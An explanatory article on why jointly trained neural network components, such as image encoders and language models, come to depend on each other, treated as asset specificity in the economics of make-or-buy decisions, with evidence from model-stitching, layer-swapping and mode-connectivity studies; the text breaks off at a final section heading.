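# Co-adaptation of jointly trained neural components as a form of asset specificity

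## What is the argument that trained AI components are hard to trade?

Many AI systems that answer questions about pictures consist of two neural networks. An image encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers, and a language model turns those numbers and the user's question into a written answer. Suppose a company has trained the two networks together, and another supplier now offers a better encoder. If the company replaces the old encoder with the new one and changes nothing else, the system will usually work much worse or not at all.

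The argument starts from co-adaptation, the mutual dependence that components develop when they are trained together. A component is any part of an AI system that someone could in principle replace, such as a block of layers, an encoder, a small add-on or a whole model. Economists describe a similar situation in industry, where a machine can be worth a great deal to one customer and little to anyone else, and they use it to explain why firms make some things and buy others. By analogy, AI capabilities would be hard to trade as separate parts and would tend to collect in integrated systems.

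Engineers already deal with the technical side of this problem in their daily work. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how further training of an encoder changes its output, so the language model needs recalibrating too. This work has to be repeated for every new subject area and every stronger language model.

### Layers, training and the notation h(f(x))

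A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, and it runs in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, applies a simple curve or cut-off to each result, and passes the new list on. The numbers in the new list are called activations, and together they form the layer's representation of the input. If the input is a photograph of a dog, the information that it shows a dog is usually spread across hundreds or thousands of activations, and another network can represent the same information with quite a different pattern of activations.

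Training sets a network's weights by reducing the loss, a single number measuring how far the network's output is from the wanted output. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples. Engineers can freeze some of the weights, holding them fixed while the rest change. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, typically on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

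A frozen component still affects how its neighbour trains. Backpropagation finds an encoder's gradient by working backwards from the loss through the language model, even when that model is frozen. So the encoder can become closely fitted to a language model that never changes.

Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of networks made of separable modules, write the simplest kind of network as a chain of functions, one per layer. It is possible to cut such a chain anywhere. Call everything before the cut f and everything after it h. For an input x, the front part produces the representation f(x), and the back part turns this into the output h(f(x)). In the opening case f is the encoder and h is the language model. (The user's question also enters h, but the notation can leave it out.)

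Joint training adjusts f and h at once to reduce the loss on h(f(x)). Only the final output counts towards the loss, so f(x) can take any form, provided that h suits it. If another supplier's encoder, f′, replaces f, the output becomes h(f′(x)), but the weights of h still fit the patterns that came from f. The calculation cannot run if the two encoders produce lists of different lengths, and it may produce nonsense even if the lengths match. The swap loss is the fall in performance when someone replaces a component and changes nothing else.

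Most picture-reading systems connect the encoder to the language model through a small network, usually called a projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take in. According to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), developers typically train the projector alone first, then train it together with the language model. If the encoder and the language model both stay frozen throughout, the projector is a stitching layer.

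Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a swap in *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*. To reduce computation, they trained an image encoder with a smaller stand-in for Llama-3B, a language model from Meta, and then connected it to the real Llama-3B with no further training. The stand-in kept Llama's first 16 layers and replaced 11 later ones with a single layer. They tested the encoder on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a given object. When the early layers were exactly as in Llama, the encoder scored 70.4% with the stand-in and 80.1% with Llama itself, close to the 81.7% scored by an encoder trained directly with Llama.

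They then made a second stand-in by also retraining every other early layer. The encoder fitted to this version did better with its own partner, at 84.4%, but dropped to 22.3% in Llama. Guessing would score about half, so many of the replies were probably not usable answers. In a third version, with most of the early layers gone, a request to describe a photograph of two lambs got the reply "There is no image provided." The language model was the same Llama in all three cases, but the encoder's training partner had moved further away from it in some than in others.

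The dependence also runs the other way. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) describes retraining a language model after removing some of its layers. This changed the model's internal representations, so the projector, which suited the old ones, needed retraining too.

### Make or buy

A firm that needs an input can make it or buy it. A carmaker, for example, can press its own body panels or order them from a supplier. Economists call this the make-or-buy question. The classic treatment is Oliver Williamson's transaction cost economics, which is also the title of his 2009 Nobel lecture. It looks at the costs of dealing with other people, as distinct from the costs of production. As Chassagnon (2021) notes in *Atmosphere, private ordering, and industrial pluralism*, much of Williamson's answer rests on asset specificity. This is the degree to which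 an asset loses value outside its present use or relationship.

A press tool cut for one model of car is a highly specific asset, unlike a delivery van. Once a supplier has paid for the tool, the carmaker can push for a lower price because the supplier has nowhere else to use it. The amount at stake is the tool's value to its present user minus its value to the next-best user, which economists call an appropriable quasi-rent. Because both sides can foresee this problem, they may write a long and expensive contract, or the carmaker may decide to own the tool. An encoder that works with one language model but fails with another seems to be specific in much the same way.

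*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task such as translation, rather than a single all-purpose agent. Users would need to know what a service does but not how it works inside, as is standard in software engineering. Complex services could be built by combining specialised ones, some of which coordinate the others. If the specialised parts lose most of their value when moved to another system, a market in them may be harder to establish than the proposal suggests.

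### The four premises

The argument against easy trade has four premises:

1. Components trained together depend on each other.
2. Because of this dependence a component is worth less in another system, even after adaptation.
3. That loss makes exchange between separate owners costly compared with integration.
4. AI capabilities therefore gather in integrated systems.

Each of these can fail separately, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

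The experiment with Llama supports the claim of dependence, but developers can avoid much of that dependence. Wu and colleagues made the encoder represent each patch of an image with one entry from a fixed codebook of 16,384. They fitted an encoder to a very small language model, then moved it to a model about six times larger from a related family. The larger model's average over ten tests rose from 46.7% to 60.0% with no retraining of the language model. However, all the language models involved had already been trained to read that codebook. The encoders also remained partly tied to particular language models. The encoder fitted to the small model did better with small models of the same or a related family than a second encoder, which had been fitted to a larger model of another design. The second encoder did better with that larger model.

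Developers can also skip joint training. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, connected language models to encoders for three-dimensional shapes and found that training only the projector was competitive with joint training. It also processed about twice as many examples in the same time and left the language model's existing skills unchanged.

A large swap loss is not enough to support the claim about lost value, because a buyer would usually adapt a new encoder after installing it. The claim also depends on adaptation cost, which is the data, computing and labour needed to make the replacement component work in its new system, and on residual loss, which is the performance still missing afterwards. A swap that causes a severe initial loss can still have a low adaptation cost.

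The most striking example of cheap repair is in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026). Lee, O'Neill and colleagues joined the image encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, another developer's language model, which has 743 billion weights and cannot process images on its own. Both components stayed frozen. The stitching layer between them had about 50 million weights, less than 0.01% as many as the language model. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions with images from many academic subjects, the combination scored 56.8%, compared with 42.3% for GLM-5.2 without the images.

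The stitched model scored only 39.6% on questions that required comparing several pictures, against 37.8% without the pictures, and nearly half of its replies to these questions contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Lee and colleagues had trained the stitching layer only on single images, so more varied training might fix some of this. They also don't report the most important comparison for the argument, which is with a version of GLM-5.2 trained jointly with the same encoder, so the size of the residual loss is unknown.

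Even if the loss is real and lasting, trade between separate owners is not necessarily the more costly option. If adapting a new encoder costs $200,000 in computing and labour, the company pays that sum whether it bought the encoder from an outside supplier or had its own staff build it separately. Adaptation cost by itself is a reason to replace components less often. The case for integration depends on costs that arise only, or mainly, when the owners are different. Bargaining may be one source of such costs. Secrecy may be another, since an outside supplier can fit an encoder to a language model from the start only if the model's owner gives access to its internal workings.

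A third difficulty is judging a component's quality before paying for it. The direct way is to build and train a complete system for every pairing. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 70 encoders and three language models, 210 systems in all, and checked whether tests that need less computation would have predicted the results. Tests of the encoder alone gave rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.60, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted ranking. Such tests are a poor guide for a buyer, but these correlations do not prove that the best encoder changes from one language model to the next, because the tests may measure the wrong skills.

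A second kind of test did much better. It takes a set of captioned pictures and checks whether pictures that are close together in the encoder's representations have captions that are close together in the language model's. This gave correlations between 0.82 and 0.90 and needed no training. So a better test can reduce the work of choosing a component.

Finally, the difficulty of trading components leads to integrated systems only if no other factor outweighs it. One such factor is that a specialised supplier can spread one large investment over many customers. Google trained SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, on 40 billion image–text samples, and few buyers would want to repeat that.

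Recent evidence suggests that developers may not need to pretrain a vision encoder before training it with a language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained whole systems from scratch with the same total compute, including any used to pretrain the encoder. An encoder that started from random weights and learned alongside the language model did as well as pretrained encoders. When pretraining took 60% of the compute, the finished system was clearly worse. Even when they left pretraining compute out of the total, more pretraining improved object recognition but not question answering about pictures.

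This weakens the case for buying an encoder, at least for a developer that is training a large system anyway. But Brown and colleagues found only equality, and they prepared all the encoders themselves, so they did not directly test a supplier's best product.

### Technical integration and ownership integration

"Integrated" can refer to technical integration, where capabilities sit in one jointly trained system, or to ownership integration, where one firm owns the components, whether or not they were trained together. It is easy to conflate the two in this argument, but the evidence for each is different.

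AI systems that read images have become much more technically integrated. According to Brown and colleagues, early systems kept a ready-made encoder frozen, later ones continued training it together with the language model, and Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch inside the larger system. Some recent models have no separate encoder.

Much of this happened without any change of ownership. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba started from Google's published SigLIP 2 weights. The team first trained only the connecting layers, on about 67 billion tokens (a token is a word fragment or a small piece of an image). They then unfroze everything and trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more. Alibaba ended up with a tightly fitted system that contains a competitor's component, without having to buy Google's laboratory.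 Companies can reuse each other's designs in the same way. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model whose encoder follows the design of an earlier Qwen model and stays trainable throughout, so that it can learn specifically Korean material.

The opposite combination is also possible. One company can own a translation model and an image model, train them separately, and connect them only through text. The work of Lee and colleagues involved neither kind of integration, since the encoder came from one company, the language model from another, and a third party trained the component between them.

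So the argument may explain why engineers integrate the networks but not why one firm would own both. If a supplier releases copies of its weights, the buyer can do the joint training alone, even when the networks depend strongly on each other. If the supplier keeps its weights secret and sells only access, the two firms can train jointly only under a contract that lets gradients pass between their computers, and a merger looks more attractive.

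## Why do components trained together come to depend on each other?

In joint training, each component changes in response to the current state of the other. Take the chain h(f(x)) and a training example for which the output is too low. For each number in the representation f(x), backpropagation computes whether raising it would raise the output, which depends on h. If h multiplies the first number by 0.8, training adjusts f to raise that number, but if h multiplies it by −0.8, training adjusts f to lower it. The same step also adjusts h, changing weights that receive large numbers from f much more than weights that receive numbers near zero.

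In the simplest case, the output ŷ is v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …, where the z's are the activations of the hidden units that make up the representation and the v's are the weights of h. If y is the target output and the loss is ½(ŷ − y)², the gradient for zᵢ is (ŷ − y)vᵢ and the gradient for vᵢ is (ŷ − y)zᵢ. So the update to f depends on the current weights of h, and the update to h depends on the current output of f.

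Training starts from random weights, so h begins with 0.8 or −0.8 by chance. Over many thousands of steps, f's features adapt to that starting value, and h's later calculations adapt to those features. In a second run from different random weights, the same hidden unit may end up with the opposite sign or a different role. Both runs can reach the same loss because the loss does not depend on which hidden unit carries which feature.

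### Many codes for one function

Suppose that f and h are both linear, meaning that each only multiplies its input by a matrix (a table of weights), with no curve or cut-off in between. Write f and h for the matrices themselves, and let M be any invertible matrix, which is one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, exactly undoes. Then

(hM⁻¹)(Mf) = h(M⁻¹M)f = hf.

The changed front Mf and the changed back hM⁻¹ together compute the same function as the original pair. M can rotate the representation, stretch it or mix all the units, so infinitely many pairs are equally good. But the original front with the changed back computes hM⁻¹f, which is usually a different function.

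Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey changes of this kind, which alter a network's weights but leave its output the same for every input. Practical networks allow fewer of these changes than linear ones because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit between layers. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In a ReLU network, an engineer can still reorder the hidden units if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, which is called permutation symmetry. The engineer can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). This is called positive-scaling symmetry. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works with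 any such function, but rescaling fails with smooth curves such as tanh.

Reordering alone gives a layer with d units d! possible arrangements. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at 10 to the power 55,109. The arrangement a training run arrives at depends on its random seed.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a further freedom in their attention layers, which compare positions in a text. Each comparison multiplies a "query" by a "key", and Zhao and colleagues show that transforming the query weights by an invertible matrix leaves this product unchanged if a matching change to the key weights cancels it. A coding difference causes trouble only where it crosses the cut between f and h, and both sets of weights are in the same layer, so this freedom doesn't affect a buyer who replaces whole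 layers.

For example, two networks might both learn the target y = 2a − b. Network A's hidden units carry (a, b), and its readout, the final set of weights, is (2, −1). Network B's hidden units carry the same features in the opposite order, (b, a), so its readout is (−1, 2).

| Front | Readout | Calculation for a = 3, b = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (a, b) | A: (2, −1) | 2×3 − 1×1 | 5 |
| B: (b, a) | B: (−1, 2) | −1×1 + 2×3 | 5 |
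| A: (a, b) | B: (−1, 2) | −1×3 + 2×1 | −1 |
| A with its units exchanged: (b, a) | B: (−1, 2) | −1×1 + 2×3 | 5 |

Networks A and B both compute 2a − b exactly, using the same two features, a and b, but their units hold those features in opposite order. A's front therefore fails with B's readout. The hybrid computes 2b − a, so its error is 3(b − a). If a and b were almost equal in the test data, combining the two parts would look nearly harmless. Exchanging the hybrid's two units removes the error completely, without retraining.

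### Differences that a simple map cannot undo

Networks can differ in what information their fronts keep as well as in how they encode it. Suppose developers trained network C only on data in which b was always 1. Its front carries only a, and its readout computes 2a − 1. For a = 3 and b = 1, it gives 5, as A and B do. But A's readout also needs b, and no map placed after C's front can recover b, because the front has discarded it. Someone would have to retrain the front or add a part that reads the input again.

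Components can also make errors that cancel out. Suppose an irrelevant quantity n, such as the brightness of a photograph, affects both hidden units of network D, so that they carry a + n and b + 2n. With the readout (2, −1), the output is 2(a + n) − (b + 2n) = 2a − b, which is correct. For a = 3, b = 1 and n = 1, the units hold 4 and 3, and the output is 5. Replacing the second unit with a more accurate one that carries b alone makes the system worse, because the output becomes 2×4 − 1 = 7. No map can repair this, because a + n and b are not enough to determine a.

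In the economic argument, a difference in code adds only to the adaptation cost, while missing features and broken cancellations can also leave a residual loss.

### Dropout and the fragile middle layers

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, used "co-adaptation" for the case in which a hidden unit helps only alongside several other specific units. They were concerned that units inside one network would cancel each other's errors in a way that hurt accuracy, because such units can fit the training examples very well and then fail on new ones.

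Their remedy was dropout, which leaves out each hidden unit with a probability of one half on every training example. For any given unit, then, no other unit is always present to cancel its errors. In network D, the error n would show up in the output whenever one of the two units was missing, and training would then remove n from both. After training, all the units are active, and their outgoing weights are halved to compensate for the larger number of active units.

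On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors on the test set. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when it also left out a fifth of the pixels. The features in the first layer also became simpler and looked more like pen strokes. On a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

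This is indirect evidence for co-adaptation, because Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy on new examples and did not try replacing units. They also point out that dropout works like averaging the predictions of a huge number of different networks, which is a good way to reduce errors whether or not the units had been compensating for one another.

Two years later, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, ran an experiment much closer to a component swap. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. An eight-layer network trained on B classified 62.5% of B's test images correctly. They then kept and froze its first n layers, gave the later layers new random weights, and trained those layers on B again. The task, the data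 and the lower layers were unchanged.

With one or two frozen layers, the rebuilt network did as well as the original. With three to six it did worse, though the drop was largest at four and five and had almost disappeared by six. At seven there was little left to relearn. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other in a way that retraining the upper layers alone could not restore. When they trained the lower layers too, the drop disappeared.

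Training the new upper layers from a random start did not find a good set of weights, although one existed. The original upper layers had worked well with the same frozen lower layers, so missing information cannot explain the result. Coding conventions cannot explain it either, because the new upper layers were free to learn whatever code the frozen ones used. A better training method might have found good weights, so the experiment does not show that any loss must remain after adaptation.

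Moving frozen layers from a network trained on task A to a new network for task B tested the effect of changing the task. The resulting drop in performance had two causes. For layers three to five, most of it came from broken co-adaptation, which the same-task experiment had already measured. For layers six and seven, most of it came from features that were too specific to A's classes. When A and B were made as different as possible, with man-made objects in one and natural objects in the other, the drop at the last transferable layer was 25%, compared with 8% when the classes were split at random. Someone who saw only the total drop could easily mistake the effect of changing the task for co-adaptation.

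Moving the layers from A to B and then training everything gave results 1.6% better on average than training on B alone. So a component that loses value when it is moved can, after further training, be worth more than a new one. The evidence is limited because each network took nine and a half days to train, leaving few measurements per layer.

### Common training and the averaging test

If arbitrary choices early in training cause much of the dependence, networks that share those choices should be more compatible. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of a network, trained them on the same images in different random orders, and mixed their weights in varying proportions. Mixing makes sense only if units in the same position serve the same function in both networks. In an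 equal mix of networks A and B from the example, both hidden units carry (a + b)/2 and the readout is (½, ½), so for a = 3 and b = 1 the output is 2 instead of 5.

When the copies separated at the very beginning, the mixtures did no better than random guessing, except in the smallest network, even though both copies had started from identical random weights. When the copies first trained together for a while, every mixture worked about as well as the two copies themselves. This took 3% of the training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if the error stays low all along the line between their weights.

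The experiment is good evidence that the copies share a code, but it does not measure swap loss, because mixing weights is different from swapping.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested how much of the barrier between networks trained entirely separately comes from the order of their units, by reordering one network's units to match the other's and then mixing the weights. Their fastest method searches one layer at a time for the order that makes the two sets of weights most similar, and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds and needs no data.

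The barrier disappeared for wide versions of ResNet-20 trained on small photographs. It shrank by 67% on ImageNet, and a barrier remained between narrow networks. The remaining barrier could come from other symmetries, from real differences in what the networks had learned, or from a failure to find the best order, and the method cannot distinguish these causes. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering connects, so the successes depend on how ordinary training behaves and do not follow from the networks' design.

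They also used the method to merge two networks trained on different mixtures of the same 100 classes. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not higher accuracy, and it performed worse than a network trained on all the data.

Reordering units is often not enough for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that barriers can persist after reordering, but that a richer set of symmetries gives paths with little or no extra loss between separately trained image transformers and between separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. Some other networks have part of each unit's weights fixed in advance, so that the units are no longer interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that such networks are linearly mode connected without any alignment. These results suggest that a good part of the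 incompatibility between separately trained networks comes from differences in how they encode what they learn.

### Moving layers around inside a transformer

Most layers of a transformer can work outside their original place, even though all the layers trained together from start to finish. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The altered models made the same top prediction as the originals 72–95% of the time. Removing or moving the first layer, however, was catastrophic.

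Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went further with Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, by skipping whole blocks of middle layers, running them in reverse order and shuffling them. In each case performance declined gradually as more layers were involved, and it fell most on mathematics and reasoning tasks. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did far more damage than leaving them out. So the middle layers do different jobs, but they seem to represent information in a common way.

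The likely reason is a design feature called a residual connection. Each layer reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its result to it, instead of producing a new list for the next layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites earlier work in which image networks survived the deletion of layers only if they had such connections. Yosinski and colleagues' network had no residual connections, which may partly explain why its middle layers were so fragile. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout also helps, because the GPT-2 models, which were trained with it, were more robust than another family of models.

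Some transformers become much less accurate when their layers are reordered. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) examined transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Over 60 datasets, average accuracy fell from 80.6% to 65.0% when the layers ran in a random order and to 68.2% when they ran in reverse.

### Joining a model to its own descendant

Developers usually make an assistant by taking a base model, which has learned to predict text, and training it further on example dialogues and human preferences. The base model and the assistant therefore share nearly all their training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other with no stitching layer between them. Laubrock did this for OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers publish intermediate versions, and used the version from just after training on example dialogues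 as the assistant.

Every hybrid produced fluent text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2. When judging whether factual statements were true, the hybrids scored within or very close to the range of the two models they came from.

On a harder task the results were less orderly. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary, and Laubrock scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and a negative score means ranking the texts the wrong way round. The Apertus base model scored 0.43 and its fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the fine-tuned version and the other 24 from the base model scored −0.50, lower than both parents, while one with only the first layer from the fine-tuned version scored 0.73, higher than both. Six of 18 Apertus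 hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of their parents. These scores are close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts, so they may exaggerate the effect. Still, fluent output does not prove that a swap has left everything else intact.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured the dependence between early and late layers more directly, in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Zhou found the first point at which the two models in a pair would choose different next words, then measured how much the instruction-tuned model's late layers raised the score of that model's choice relative to the base model's choice. The late layers raised it by 2.44 when they followed their own early layers and by 0.76 when they followed the base model's. On this scale, the difference of 1.68 multiplies the odds in favor of the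 instruction-tuned model's choice by about five.

The late layers depended on something that the early layers had learned to compute, rather than on the code used to represent it. The models in each pair had the same units in the same order. When Zhou also fitted a rotation to line up their representations, the effect was almost unchanged (1.61 before and 1.62 after, on held-out prompts), because a rotation could not supply the missing computation.

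Further training does not always create such dependence. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics, the late layers worked just as well with the base model's early layers as with their own. They raised the score of OpenMath2's choices on mathematical prompts by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after their own. Zhou then trained pairs of models to give identical responses and varied only how the prompt asked for them. One model in each pair learned from ordinary instructions and the other from made-up codes. Learning the codes made the late layers more dependent on their own early layers in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.6 on one base model and 4.2 on another. Because the responses were the same, a buyer who tested only the finished models could not have told which one had the more closely fitted parts.

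## How much work does it take to make a swapped component function again?

The smallest repair leaves both networks unchanged and trains a converter between them. If the front f_A comes from network A and the back h_B from network B, the repaired system computes h_B(S(f_A(x))), where S is the converter, called a stitching layer. S is usually an affine map, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. In the earlier example, where the hidden units of A and B carry a and b in opposite orders, the right S exchanges the two numbers.

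*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty, a measure of residual loss, as the loss with the best possible stitching layer S minus the loss of the original network that supplies the back. In practice nobody knows the best S, so researchers train one as well as they can, and a poor training method makes the measured penalty larger than the true one.

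### Three ways to train a stitching layer

Direct matching makes the converted representation resemble the one that B's own front produces for the same input. Over a set of inputs x, it minimises the squared distance

‖S(f_A(x)) − f_B(x)‖².

Fitting an affine S is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve exactly without iterative training. It requires no labels, and B's owner would have to supply only B's representations of some sample inputs.

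Final-feature matching makes the comparison further along, after B's later layers have done their work. If h*_B stands for h_B without its final readout, the quantity to minimise is

‖h*_B(S(f_A(x))) − h*_B(f_B(x))‖².

This also needs no labels, but the gradients must pass back through B's frozen layers. Whoever trains S therefore needs access to B's weights, or the cooperation of someone who has that access.

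Task-loss training minimises ℓ(h_B(S(f_A(x))), y), where y is the correct answer and ℓ measures the error. This loss doesn't compare S's output with B's own representations, so S may produce any numbers that B's back turns into the right answer.

Direct matching doesn't account for how a small error at the junction may grow as it passes through B's later layers. It also targets errors even in parts of the representation that those layers don't use.

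### Early experiments with image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with those of three similar networks. The original AlexNet's first answer was wrong for 43% of ImageNet pictures, while the hybrids without a stitching layer were wrong more than 99% of the time.

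They then trained a linear S on the task loss. When they replaced only the first layer, the error returned to 43% for all three networks. When they replaced the first five layers, the error was 50% with a front trained on ImageNet and 65% with one trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The swap loss for the ImageNet front was therefore more than 56 points, and the residual loss was 7. The residual loss for the Places front was 22 points, probably because its deeper layers had specialised in a different task.

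Bansal and colleagues stitched together pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this added at most 3 points of error, wherever they joined the networks. On ImageNet, they stitched networks trained without labels to one trained with labels, which added at most 5 points of error.

They also tried an upgrade that a buyer might want. Putting the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 pictures into one trained on 10,000 made the second network more accurate, even though only S was trained to connect them. Layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but the reverse swap did not help.

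S might have learned the task by itself. To check this, Bansal and colleagues used a front with random weights, and the penalty was high except at the earliest layers. Retraining the whole back was a less informative test because it could give good results even with an untrained front. A buyer who repairs a system by extensive retraining may therefore unknowingly train the rest of the system to do the purchased component's job.

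*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods on three kinds of image network. Task-loss training recovered nearly all of ResNet-20's accuracy at most layers, and 80% of it in the worst case. Direct matching often worked fairly well but collapsed at several layers. Starting task-loss training from the least-squares solution gave the most stable results.

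These results are better than one might expect from the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who restarted the upper layers from random weights. Stitching instead keeps upper layers that already work well together, so only the converter needs training.

### Joining encoders from different companies

The early experiments used fairly small networks, mostly trained on the same pictures. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined large encoders that had much less in common. Meta's DINOv2 learned from about 142 million pictures without labels or captions, while Google's SigLIP 2 learned from pictures paired with text. Both have 24 layers.

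Their S was a small two-layer network with a ReLU that converted each image patch separately. The main test was fMoW, a collection of satellite images in 62 categories such as ports and hospitals, with 14,260 for training and 1,612 for testing. DINOv2 alone scored 46.7% with only a linear readout trained on top, and SigLIP 2 alone scored 53.5% with the same setup.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of hybrids joined at different layers. In every row the last step was training on the task loss, but in some rows one of the matching methods was applied to S first.

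| Front → back, and preparation of S | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, none | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, direct matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, final-feature matching | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, none | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
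| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, direct matching | 35.8 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, final-feature matching | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

(Mai and colleagues give the 59.8% at layer 6 as 55.8% elsewhere in the same paper.)

With DINOv2 in front and the junction at layer 2, S reached 25.1% accuracy when trained on task loss alone and 51.7% after final-feature matching. The frozen layers and images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how S was trained. Mai and colleagues think the gradient guides S poorly when it has to pass through 22 frozen layers. Direct matching made the representations at the junction almost identical, but the final features still differed considerably, especially when the junction was early.

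The form of S also mattered at layer 2, where a linear S reached 26.1% in this direction, about half as much as the two-layer network, though it reached 50.3% in the other direction. At layer 22 the two forms were within about two points of each other.

The hybrids joined at layer 22 scored about 72%, far above either encoder with a linear readout. Most of that gain came from what S had learned about satellite pictures, not from combining the encoders. As a control, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of S into a single encoder at the same place and trained it the same way, which they call self-stitching. At layer 22 this raised DINOv2 to 69.9% and SigLIP 2 to 68.9%. The better hybrid beat the better control by 2.3 points, or 37 test pictures. It was right about 47 pictures that both controls got wrong, but wrong about 40 that both got right.

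The advantage was small but fairly consistent. The hybrid beat both controls in 20 of 22 comparisons across four datasets, with joins at several depths and in both directions. So there is little sign of a residual loss for these two encoders once S is well trained.

Results were worse when the front came from CLIP, an older encoder from OpenAI. CLIP's front joined to DINOv2's back at layer 22 reached 64.0%, about six points less than self-stitched DINOv2. The reverse pairing reached 71.9%, compared with 60.7% for self-stitched CLIP. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak front discards information that no later layer can recover, as in the earlier example of network C. But when the join was at layer 14, CLIP's front with DINOv2's back beat both controls, so CLIP may discard the relevant information only in its later layers.

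A buyer may not need a new S for each task. Mai and colleagues trained one S by final-feature matching on 1.1 million general pictures, then fitted only a linear readout for each task. On the satellite pictures, it scored less than one point below an S trained on satellite pictures. On a set of butterfly and moth species, it did as well or better.

### Sharing layers to save computation

Some systems run two or more encoders on every picture because the encoders pick up different information. Mai and colleagues used stitching to reduce the computation this takes. In their design, the encoders share one set of early layers, and stitching layers pass the shared output to each encoder's separate later layers.

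One test of layer sharing used a picture-reading system with two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and a language model of about three billion weights. Running both encoders in full doubles the encoder computation. Sharing 22 of the 23 layers in use added only 4.3% to the computation of a single encoder, and the system kept 45% of the improvement from the second encoder. Sharing 14 layers added 39% and kept 84% of the improvement.

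Those percentages are averages over five scores, which differed a lot. With 22 shared layers, the system kept about 80% of the improvement on two general tests of perception and reasoning, but only 16% on questions with a number as the answer. The full improvement was modest. On the number questions, the score rose from 58.7% to 61.6%.

The savings in time and memory are easier to see with four encoders, which together take 96 milliseconds per picture and about 6 gigabytes of memory on one A100 graphics processor. Sharing 14 layers reduces this to 44 milliseconds and 3 gigabytes. So layers from separately trained encoders can replace one another well enough to be useful, though the system loses some of what made each encoder distinctive.

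### What a working stitch proves

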